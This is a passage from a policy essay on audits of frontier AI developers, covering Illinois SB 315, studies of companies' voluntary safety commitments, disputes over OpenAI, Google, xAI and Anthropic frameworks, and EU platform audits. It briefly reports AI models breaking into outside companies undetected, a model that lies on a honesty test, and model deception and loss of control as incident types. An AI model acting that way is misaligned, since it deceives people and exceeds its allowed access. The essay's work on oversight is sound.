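The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with "the requirements of this Section." A company that becomes a large developer after 2028 has 90 days before this duty begins. The section contains the framework duty, the reports that developers publish with new models, and a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, so on a plain reading the auditor has to examine all of these. The duty to report critical safety incidents and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so an auditor could check whether a company followed its own incident response plan,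 which the framework must include, without having to check whether it reported incidents to the state on time.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The Act does not create a licence for auditors or designate anyone to write the auditing standards it refers to.

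The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act. The developer may require that these materials be read on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These rules protect trade secrets and security, but they could make it difficult to compare two long sets of records. The clause refers only to "materials" and does not expressly mention interviews with staff or access to a running model, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act would give its assessors access to both staff and systems.

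The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied," describe and explain any material deviation, and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also disclose the auditor's methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff real authority. This goes beyond checking promises, since an auditor could find that a company kept every promise this year but that the executive responsible had no power to stop a launch.

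Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to state officials. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

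The ban on false statements covers materially misleading claims about whether the developer follows its framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An audit could narrow that exemption considerably in practice, because a company that read an adverse report and kept claiming to comply would struggle to argue that it acted in good faith.

The penalties are small. Only the attorney general can sue, and the limits match New York's, starting at $1 million for a first violation. The law covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty is less than one day's revenue for any of them. The same limits apply to a developer that refuses to hire an auditor at all. If an audit costs $5 million, as in the earlier illustration, the maximum fine for a first refusal would be a fifth of the audit's price. An adverse opinion carries no automatic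 penalty, because the attorney general would still have to prove a violation in court. Much of the law's effect will therefore depend on how customers, investors and journalists react to the published reports.

### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting weights and reporting publicly on safety. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their commitments. It divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using evidence that each company had itself published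 by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple scored 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's abstract puts the average for that commitment at 17% and its results section at 22.9%. The company scores that it describes fit only the lower figure.)

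A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the scores do not show that companies broke nearly half of their promises. For most of the commitments, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security might sensibly say little about it. Some points were also easy to earn, since companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the indicators on watermarking. The study does establish that careful outsiders often could not tell whether the companies had kept their word, more than a year after most of them had signed. An auditor who can read internal records could answer many of the questions that the researchers could not.

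Even with full access to a company's files, an auditor might not be able to tell whether it had kept a vaguely worded commitment. The two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6% of the combinations, and Wang and colleagues identify ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. The companies had promised, for example, to commit "generally" to "advancing privacy."

### What an auditor would have found

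More recent disputes concern specific releases, and several turn on facts that only the company has.

SB 53 faced its first prominent test within six weeks of taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. When OpenAI deploys a model with that classification internally on a large scale, its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning protection against the model causing harm on its own initiative. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards.

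OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, the company said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report described in its framework.

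OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, which mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk. But the list of required safeguards beside that description does not make such autonomy a condition, so the critics' reading seems more natural. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous.

A compliance audit would have found the relevant facts easily, since OpenAI disclosed most of them. Its main benefit would have been to let someone other than OpenAI decide what the clause meant. SB 315 gives auditors no guidance on how to interpret unclear commitments. A sensible rule, familiar from contract law, would be to read an unclear promise against the party that wrote it. Otherwise a company can excuse a broken commitment by clarifying its meaning the same day. However, an annual audit might not have reported until many months after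 the release.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, Nolan reported. The dispute then turned to the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI committed to assigning every new model a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project now accused the company of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI said that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

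Compliance audits are best suited to disputes like this one. Outsiders know that OpenAI published no tiers, but they don't know whether it assigned any privately. An auditor could settle that with a single request for documents, then report separately on whether OpenAI had published everything it was supposed to.

Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) in July that the internal models responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face seemed to have reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. An auditor would need to establish when OpenAI first had evidence of such a capability, when it specified the safeguards, and whether development continued in between. The auditor could establish all of this from training logs and committee minutes, which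 are not public.

California sued OpenAI over these incidents on November 15, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies." The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which shows that a state can pursue broken promises without an audit mandate. But it also shows how hard this is to do from outside. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, a little other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, an auditor who had compared OpenAI's promised monitoring with its actual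 logs before July might have found the gap. Under a law like SB 315, though, the auditor would have had reason to look only if the promise appeared in the framework or in a public statement about catastrophic risk.

Google and its critics have disagreed about what counts as a new release. The company opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, until April. Google called the early version experimental, but critics objected that the public was already using it. An auditor would have added little in this case, because the dates were public.

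A case from February 2026 was harder for outsiders to judge. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, describes an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance." Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. An auditor could check which model served users that week and ask to see the additional evaluations.

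The clearest breach was xAI's. In August 2025, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Any competent auditor would have reported the breach, but outsiders did too. Drew based the finding in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* on the company's own documents. A later xAI model scored 49%, which may reflect real improvement or may mean that xAI had learned to aim just below the limit.

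Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, openly removed the company's commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead."

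A compliance audit would have found nothing wrong with the change itself, because a company may revise its own policy. But an audit against the earlier version would have examined the declarations Karnofsky described and given readers an outsider's view of whether Anthropic followed its own procedures when an honest answer might have forced it to stop.

### Turning clauses into tests

An auditor has to turn each promise into a question they can answer with evidence. Two passages from the OpenAI framework show how much the wording matters. The third row of the table is an invented rewrite of the second.

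| Clause | Evidence to collect | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" | A full list of releases, with dated test results for each | A covered model with missing, partial or late results |
| Decisions on safeguards draw on the threat model and, "where needed, advice of internal or external experts" | Minutes, emails and contracts with experts | Almost nothing |
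| Two experts with no financial tie to the company review the safeguards in writing before each High-capability release | The reviews, their dates and the experts' financial declarations | A missing or late review, or an expert with a financial tie |

Suppose a company with this framework released 12 models last year. The auditor should build the list from server logs and public announcements, because the safety team's list might omit a model that the team forgot to test. Ten of the models have complete results dated before release. The eleventh model's results are dated two days after release, which is undeniably a breach, even if the company can explain it.

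The twelfth has no results because staff decided that the framework did not cover it. OpenAI's framework covers releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous threshold, and it lets an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, settle unclear cases. The auditor can check whether the committee made the decision before the release and recorded its reasons, but whether the decision was correct is a question of adequacy. Even a firm clause can therefore contain a loose definition, and xAI's argument about coding models shows how a company might use one.

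Suppose the company consulted no outside expert about any of the 12 models. The auditor still cannot report a breach of the second clause, because the committee can say it did not need advice, and a conversation with a colleague would count as internal advice anyway. The auditor can only state the fact in the report and let readers judge. The rewritten clause would solve the problem, but a company that expects an audit has an obvious reason not to adopt it.

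### Whether audits reward weaker promises

The main objection to the accountability argument is that audits could make companies reluctant to commit to ambitious frameworks. A company earns goodwill from such a framework and faces consequences only when someone shows that it fell short. Audits make such a finding more likely. The company can respond by keeping its promises, but it can also delete them, which is legal and costs less.

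Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the new law. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the framework because it designed the framework to be easy to pass.

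The example shows how a company may react when its promises become enforceable, but it is weaker evidence about audits because California doesn't require them. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is even weaker evidence, since the company blamed competition. OpenAI's experience suggests that legal duties can lead companies to add promises as well as remove them. The framework it wrote with regulators in mind included loss of control, a category that the Midas Project says is missing from OpenAI's older, voluntary policy.

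Defenders of compliance audits can reply that the law should require every framework to include certain minimum content. SB 315 partly does this by listing ten topics that frameworks must address. A company must therefore state its thresholds, but it can still set them so high that no model would reach them for years. To prevent that, the state would have to specify how much safety is enough, and the main appeal of the accountability argument was that the state could avoid doing so.

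Accounting offers a possible compromise. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules, so neither Congress nor the audited company has to. Gallagher would like something similar for AI but concedes that none exists. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

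Some companies might welcome a stricter minimum because it would also bind their competitors, which would weaken the reason Kaplan gave for retreating. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert warned that a stronger law could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering smaller rivals.

Another reply is that companies must explain themselves when they weaken a framework. SB 315 requires a published justification for every material change, but nobody has to judge its quality, and it can appear up to 30 days after the change. Anthropic's leaders explained their decision publicly and went ahead with it. The requirement would be more useful combined with an audit. If a company raised a threshold on Monday and on Wednesday began selling a model that would have crossed the old one, the auditor could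 report the two dates together. A waiting period before any weaker rule took effect would help more, but the Act does not include one.

Concern for their reputation may also discourage firms from weakening their commitments, at least when people notice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments," although it also praised the company for a comparatively detailed framework that included commitments to third-party audits. After five months of such criticism, Anthropic had not restored its earlier commitment. Reputational pressure is likely to be even less effective when a commitment was vague from the start, because the company never visibly abandons it.

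These replies weaken the objection but don't defeat it, and how much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the audit. If audits are meant to make AI safer, a law that leads companies to promise less could be worse than no law. The objection matters less if the main aim is to make companies honest, because a developer that cuts its promises down to what it actually does has at least stopped misleading people. Legislators could then see how little the developer had committed to and decide whether to set a standard of their own.

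## The regulatory-insight case: what audits tell governments and researchers

A frontier developer knows how often its safeguards failed in testing and how close each model came to a danger threshold, while the officials who regulate it mostly know what it chose to publish. The regulatory-insight argument is that audits can narrow this gap, which economists call an information asymmetry. On this view, an audit could be worthwhile even if it found no dangerous flaw or broken promise, because officials would still learn how the industry works.

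People who write rules without seeing inside AI companies tend to regulate what they can count, such as the computing thresholds in American laws. If more efficient training made those thresholds obsolete, officials might be the last to find out. Governor Newsom complained that California's first bill lacked evidence of how AI systems were developing, and audits are one way to collect such evidence.

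Making developers publish more would help, but Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot learn enough from publication alone. Some details ought to stay secret, since a full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief steal them. Others mean little to a non-specialist. A test score, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing the exact conditions of the test and whether the company held back worse results. An auditor can read the secret material, interpret it and publish a conclusion without revealing it.

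Governments and researchers could use these conclusions in four ways. An attorney general could open an investigation after an adverse finding. Legislators could revise requirements found to be too weak, or to cost a lot and achieve nothing. Officials could compare companies and focus on the worst. Researchers could find out which safeguards work. An enforcer may need only a verdict and a description of the breach, but officials can compare companies only if auditors measure the same things in the same way, and researchers need technical detail.

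### What reaches Illinois officials

The Illinois General Assembly's Act, SB 315, shows how much of what an auditor learns might reach governments and researchers. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test the security of its model weights twice a year. In 2028 its auditor discovers that the company skipped a test at a data centre where the previous one had found a serious flaw. The table shows what would happen to this hypothetical finding under the Act.

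| Stage | What the Act provides | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | The auditor reads the test schedule and the description of the flaw |
| Full report | The developer keeps it for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years | The report identifies the data centre, the flaw and the missed date |
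| Public version | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | Readers learn that the company missed a security test, but probably not where or why it mattered |
| Officials' copy | The developer sends the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general | Officials learn what the public learns |
| Agency's yearly report | Anonymised incident data, proposed changes to the Act and anything else the agency considers relevant | The finding may not appear at all |

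The relevant state agency is the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. A separate clause lets the agency and the attorney general request access to the auditor's report, but only "with redactions," on the same grounds, such as trade secrets, that apply to the public version. Surprisingly, officials may therefore get the same redacted pages as the public.

Elsewhere, the Act seems to assume that officials will hold more than this, since it exempts any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers in their possession from the state's public-records law. A developer might hand these over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain them in a lawsuit, but the audit clause gives officials no right to them. The mismatch may be a drafting slip. The developer also makes the redactions itself, and the Act does not appoint anyone to review them.

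The agency's yearly report to the legislature and the governor is not a reliable way for them to learn about audits either. The agency must include anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, but it has no express duty to mention audits. Developers must start hiring auditors in 2028, but the Act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the agency could write its first report, due by January 1, 2029, before receiving any audits.

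These limits would hinder enforcement less than legislation or research. A company would struggle to argue that the existence of a material deviation is a trade secret, and once the attorney general knows that a test is missing, the state can investigate or sue. Legislators who learn that a company skipped a test still don't know whether requiring two tests a year is sensible. Researchers who want to know which defences work need the technical passages, which a developer is most likely to redact.

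Legislators could let a few officials read full reports on the developer's premises without taking notes. The Act already lets developers impose these terms on auditors who read sensitive material. Restricting officials in the same way would avoid creating extra copies of documents that describe unrepaired flaws, which could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues expect full reports to go to regulators in some cases, and the federal FRONTIER Act would send an assessor's report to a senior official and the developer at the same time.

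Under the Illinois Act as it stands, officials could learn more from a developer than from its auditor. Large developers must send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries may well be more detailed than a redacted audit report, because they go to the agency in confidence, while the redaction clause covers documents that a developer publishes. However, the developer decides what goes into a summary, and no auditor has to check it.

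### The European Code of Practice

The European Union (EU) relies more heavily on direct reporting. Companies can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs it must give its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also submit a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market, though it can sometimes get a short extension. The public gets at most a summary, but the AI Office receives the framework unredacted, and the company may redact a model report only where national security law requires it.

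The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model. A company can skip this step if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The model report must include or link to the evaluators' available reports, subject to confidentiality, or explain why there were none.

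These evaluators have a narrower job than an Illinois auditor. They test a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but they aren't asked to judge whether the company followed its own framework. The AI Office has to judge that itself, largely from documents the company wrote. Those documents contain much of the detail that Illinois officials won't receive, but the officials will have an outside auditor's verdict. A developer that left an embarrassing test out of its model report might deceive the AI Office, unless an evaluator happened to have run the same test. An auditor with access to the company's test records could notice the omission.

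The AI Act lets the European Commission check the reports it receives. The Commission can demand further information and evaluate a model, either directly or through experts it appoints, with access to the source code if necessary. To use these powers, it needs enough staff and a reason to doubt a report.

### Social media as a test case

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offer the closest available test of whether regulators learn much from mandatory audits. The DSA imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance, publish the report and respond to the auditor's recommendations. It can redact the public version but must send the European Commission the complete one. Illinois officials might not receive complete reports, so the DSA is a fairly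 favorable test of how much regulators can learn from audits.

The first 19 reports appeared at the end of 2024. A Commission official considered the round largely a success and said that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). But according to Gjorgjiev (2026), every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion.

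Outside researchers who studied the reports were much less impressed. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the legal reviewer Holznagel (2025) found that the accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook, had mostly copied the text of the law where it was supposed to explain its audit criteria. Where the law used a vague word, EY often added the definition used by Meta, Facebook's parent company. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation." A platform could therefore define a duty leniently and pass an audit against its own definition.

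This deference produced some of the most useful information in the reports. Holznagel points out that readers could now see how Facebook interpreted the law. It counted a decision on a user's complaint as "timely" if it came within 72 hours. It treated users as frequent offenders once they had broken the rules seven times in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours. Officials who think that too lenient can now challenge a specific threshold. An AI auditor could help in the same way by publishing what each developer means by a "material" increase in a model's abilities, even without judging the definition.

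The audits' lack of technical depth was a bigger problem. The DSA is meant in large part to reduce the harm that platforms cause through recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Yet EY stated in its YouTube audit that it offered no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. Holznagel found similar statements in EY's other audits and in reports by KPMG and Deloitte.

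*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) found that audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok used inconsistent methods and had little technical depth. It traces the problem to methods that auditors borrowed from accounting. The auditors worked under a standard that relies on inspecting documents, interviewing managers and checking that a control works on the day of the visit. This is reasonable for a payments ledger, which will probably work the same way tomorrow, but a recommender system responds differently to every user and keeps changing. A platform's own explanations may also be wrong. The paper cites earlier research in which TikTok gave accounts that had never posted a comment the explanation "you commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed them.

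One proposal is for auditors to run simulated accounts and watch what a platform's algorithm does. To check the ban on targeting children with personalised advertising, an auditor could create accounts that behave like children and record the advertisements they receive. An AI auditor who confirmed that a developer had a written procedure for monitoring its models, without trying to get past the monitor, would repeat the platform auditors' mistake.

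### Whether officials can compare the results

The first round of audits did badly on comparison, one of the four uses. Tech Policy Press's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* examined how auditors had assessed recommender systems and concluded that the results depended on which firm did the audit and how it defined the key terms.

Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks," such as harm to elections or public health. Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for this but did not judge whether its conclusions were sensible. X, formerly Twitter, was the only platform to receive a negative conclusion on these duties. It was also the only one audited by the consultancy FTI, while EY, KPMG and Deloitte audited 17 of the other 18. A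 regulator cannot tell from this pattern whether X managed its risks worse than the other platforms, had a stricter auditor, or both.

The same difficulty affects comparisons over time. *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by KPMG, which does these audits itself, found that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds, while fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The platforms may have improved, but the figures appear to leave out duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion, so the share of negative findings would also fall if auditors stopped giving opinions on the most doubtful cases.

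In many cases, auditors declined to reach a conclusion because the Commission was investigating the company. In the first round, EY did this for 14 of Facebook's obligations and KPMG for six of TikTok's. They reasoned that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the DSA and notes that it leaves gaps where regulators are most worried.

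An AI auditor could also be tempted to skip matters under investigation or in litigation. For example, California is already suing OpenAI over its safeguards, and an auditor might not assess those safeguards until the case ended. SB 315 doesn't address pending investigations, but it requires the auditor to state whether the developer has substantially complied, which would make an omission harder to justify.

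DSA audits were difficult to compare even though the auditors applied one law to every platform. Comparisons would be harder in Illinois because auditors under SB 315 will mainly check each developer's compliance with its own framework, so a developer with easy promises could look better than one with demanding promises. The auditor's assessment of internal controls is a better basis for comparison, since the Act requires it for every company, but legislators would still need someone to define good controls.

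### What X's auditor found, and what the Commission punished

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The case allows a direct check of whether an auditor had spotted what a regulator later punished, because FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) had covered all three duties involved.

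| X's duty | FTI's conclusion, August 2024 | Commission's decision, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid deceptive design | Negative | Breach, because the paid "verified" checkmark misled users |
| Keep a searchable public archive of advertisements | Positive with comments on the search tool; positive on the contents | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data | Positive | Breach |

FTI was right about one of the three, though perhaps for a different reason. In its summary, FTI bases the negative conclusion on X's weak process for identifying manipulative design and does not connect it to the checkmark. FTI passed X on the other two duties. The Commission had opened its case three months before FTI started work and had sent X its preliminary findings on all three breaches six weeks before FTI finished. So the audit did not alert the Commission to anything in this case, and FTI approved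 conduct that the Commission had already provisionally found unlawful.

X then cited the audit's favourable conclusion on its advertising archive in its defence. The European Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that an audit exists to inform it and that it need not accept the result at face value. It also used details of the audit report as evidence against X. FTI's testers had failed to use the automated interface through which outsiders are supposed to search the archive, and had reported that the search results were too difficult for an average user. The Commission observed that the failed test alone pointed to a breach.

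FTI's raw observations were useful, but its conclusion was wrong, or at least far too lenient, which complicates the idea that auditors help officials by turning private facts into conclusions. A regulator who had received only FTI's ratings would have been worse informed than one who had received nothing. Illinois's redaction rules therefore matter, because a developer is more likely to remove an auditor's technical observations than the overall verdict.

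Most of the evidence came from elsewhere. The European Commission relied mainly on its own tests of the archive, which showed that X made users wait 200 seconds for a report the system could produce in 15. It also used a study by Paul Bouchaud, a researcher in France, who searched the archive for advertisements that X was known to have shown to 151 French users. Bouchaud found 52% of the advertisements in one sample and 58% in another.

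However, this case is not entirely fair to audits, because an advertising archive is public and anyone with patience can test it. Most of what officials want to know about a frontier developer is internal, and FTI was more informative about X's internal affairs. It reported that the team responsible for legal compliance had struggled to assert its authority within the company, which no outside test could have revealed. It also criticized X's risk assessment. In the section on illegal sales, X had listed five precautions without tying them to particular risks, then halved its estimate of the risk. The Commission already had this document, but FTI could question the people who had worked on it.

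Officials did not get this kind of information for a second year. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation, and Albert reports that X then changed auditors. X's *BDO audit implementation report* (2025) names the accounting firm BDO as the company's auditor for the following period. Following industry practice, BDO gave no conclusions on matters under investigation. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it had still not decided whether X had broken the systemic-risk rules, the area in which FTI had been most critical.

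### Incident reports, whistleblowers and inspectors

Since the Commission learned so much from other sources, a critic could argue that governments should invest in those instead of audits. Incident reports are the cheapest alternative. SB 315 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, so officials would hear about it long before a yearly audit.

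But the Act defines these incidents narrowly. The theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model qualifies only if somebody is killed or injured. Deception by a model qualifies only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. Regulators can learn a lot from such near misses, which an auditor examining the company's security could find. Developers also cannot report incidents they haven't noticed, as when Anthropic's models broke into three companies and nobody realised for months.

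Whistleblowers are harder to dismiss. Solarova and colleagues recall that in 2021 a Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, released internal documents showing that the company's algorithm promoted divisive and harmful posts. Three years later EY completed the first mandatory audit of Facebook without giving an opinion on how its algorithms were designed. Their design is the most important question about the platform, and Haugen had told the public more about it than EY did.

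Still, officials cannot count on employees to report problems, whereas an audit happens every year whether or not anyone is willing to risk a career. The May 2026 amendment to Illinois's SB 315 protects staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

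Government inspection is the strongest alternative to private audits. Inspectors don't depend on the company for their fees, and they can apply the same method to every company. AISI's finding that one model was much harder to break than another was meaningful because AISI had tested both. Such a comparison would be hard to get from audits by different firms.

The difficulty is that an emergency-management agency is unlikely to employ people who can test a frontier model. The May amendment would let the agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so money need not be the obstacle, but it would not give the agency power to test models or inspect offices. A government that could afford either audits or a good team of inspectors, but not both, would probably learn more from the inspectors. Where inspectors are few, they can use audits to decide which company to visit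 first, as long as they can read the auditors' reports.

### Candour and publicity

An auditor depends on employees to explain what went wrong, and employees will be more careful if their words might reach a prosecutor or a newspaper. FTI had this problem at X. It asked several times for the documents behind X's risk assessments and never received them. X redacted the records showing how senior managers approved those assessments, and FTI wrote that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence it could collect. X may have had other motives, but it knew the report would go to a regulator already investigating it.

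This partly supports the Illinois approach, since a developer that controls what officials see has less reason to hide things from its auditor. But the trade is a bad one for the state, because only the auditor would become better informed. A legislature could instead punish companies for obstructing auditors. SB 315 entitles the auditor to the necessary materials, but the penalty clause in the May amendment does not specifically mention withholding them.

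Delaying publication can also ease the conflict. Publishing a security flaw is much less dangerous once the company has fixed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both fixed flaws that government testers found in their products and then described them publicly. A law could give a few officials the full report immediately and require the developer to publish more of it later. Researchers would have to wait, but they would eventually see which safeguards had failed and how.

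Someone would have to make sure the later release happened, because officials can be as secretive as companies. When X published a censored version of its risk assessment, the Commission refused a request for the full document on the general presumption that such reports should stay confidential. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, criticized the Commission for not examining the document to see what it could release. Illinois has written a similar presumption into law by exempting every unredacted audit report from public-records requests, with no requirement to reconsider once the secrets in it are out of date.

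## The case for voluntary audits

Someone who accepts that outside examiners find serious faults can still oppose a mandate. Government testers found flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products because the companies invited them, and defenders of voluntary audits see little need to require audits that companies already allow. They expect customers and investors to reward companies that can prove their products are safe, and they think private agreements can keep up with the technology better than a statute can. They also argue that an audit shows a company's confidence in its products only if the company chose it.

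The Trump administration broadly takes this view. On September 29, 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

### How developers use outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has described how its members use third-party assessments. Some assessors check the developer's own work. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, for example, an assessor can rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring. The Forum writes that such reruns often reveal subtle problems, such as a scoring error or a result that changes when someone slightly rewords the prompt. An assessor can also check whether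 a test measures the right thing, since a model may answer questions about microbes well without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

Other assessors use their own methods. The Forum mentions METR, which measures how well models can do AI research on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming. Developers also hire specialists, such as biologists, to help design internal tests. The Forum counts this help as third-party assessment but acknowledges that it is less about evaluating the developer's safety claims. A company could therefore report a lot of outside involvement even if no outsider had checked its conclusions.

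The members' main argument for flexibility is that different models need different amounts of scrutiny. A quick check of the developer's results may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while one close to a threshold may justify weeks of independent testing. The Forum reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. A law that required the same examination of every model would waste some of their time on harmless ones.

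The Forum's account is weaker evidence about how much scrutiny developers accept. It covers approaches that members have "used or considered," without reporting how often they used each one or what the assessors found. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how much they can examine, and the Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. The account also excludes auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope. It shows that voluntary evaluation is an established practice, but an audit of whether a company keeps its promises would go further.

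### What a company signals by choosing an audit

Economists use the word "signal" for a costly choice that reveals something a company's own assurances cannot. Suppose that a clean audit report wins a developer $30 million in new contracts, a bad one loses it $40 million, and the audit costs $5 million. A careful developer has a 5% chance of a bad report and a careless one has a 60% chance. (All of these figures are invented.) In millions of dollars, the expected gain from volunteering is

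careful developer: 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 40 − 5 = 21.5

careless developer: 0.40 × 30 − 0.60 × 40 − 5 = −17

When audits are voluntary, careful developers choose to have them and careless ones don't, so customers learn something about a developer from that choice alone. If the law requires both to be audited, having had an audit no longer distinguishes a company.

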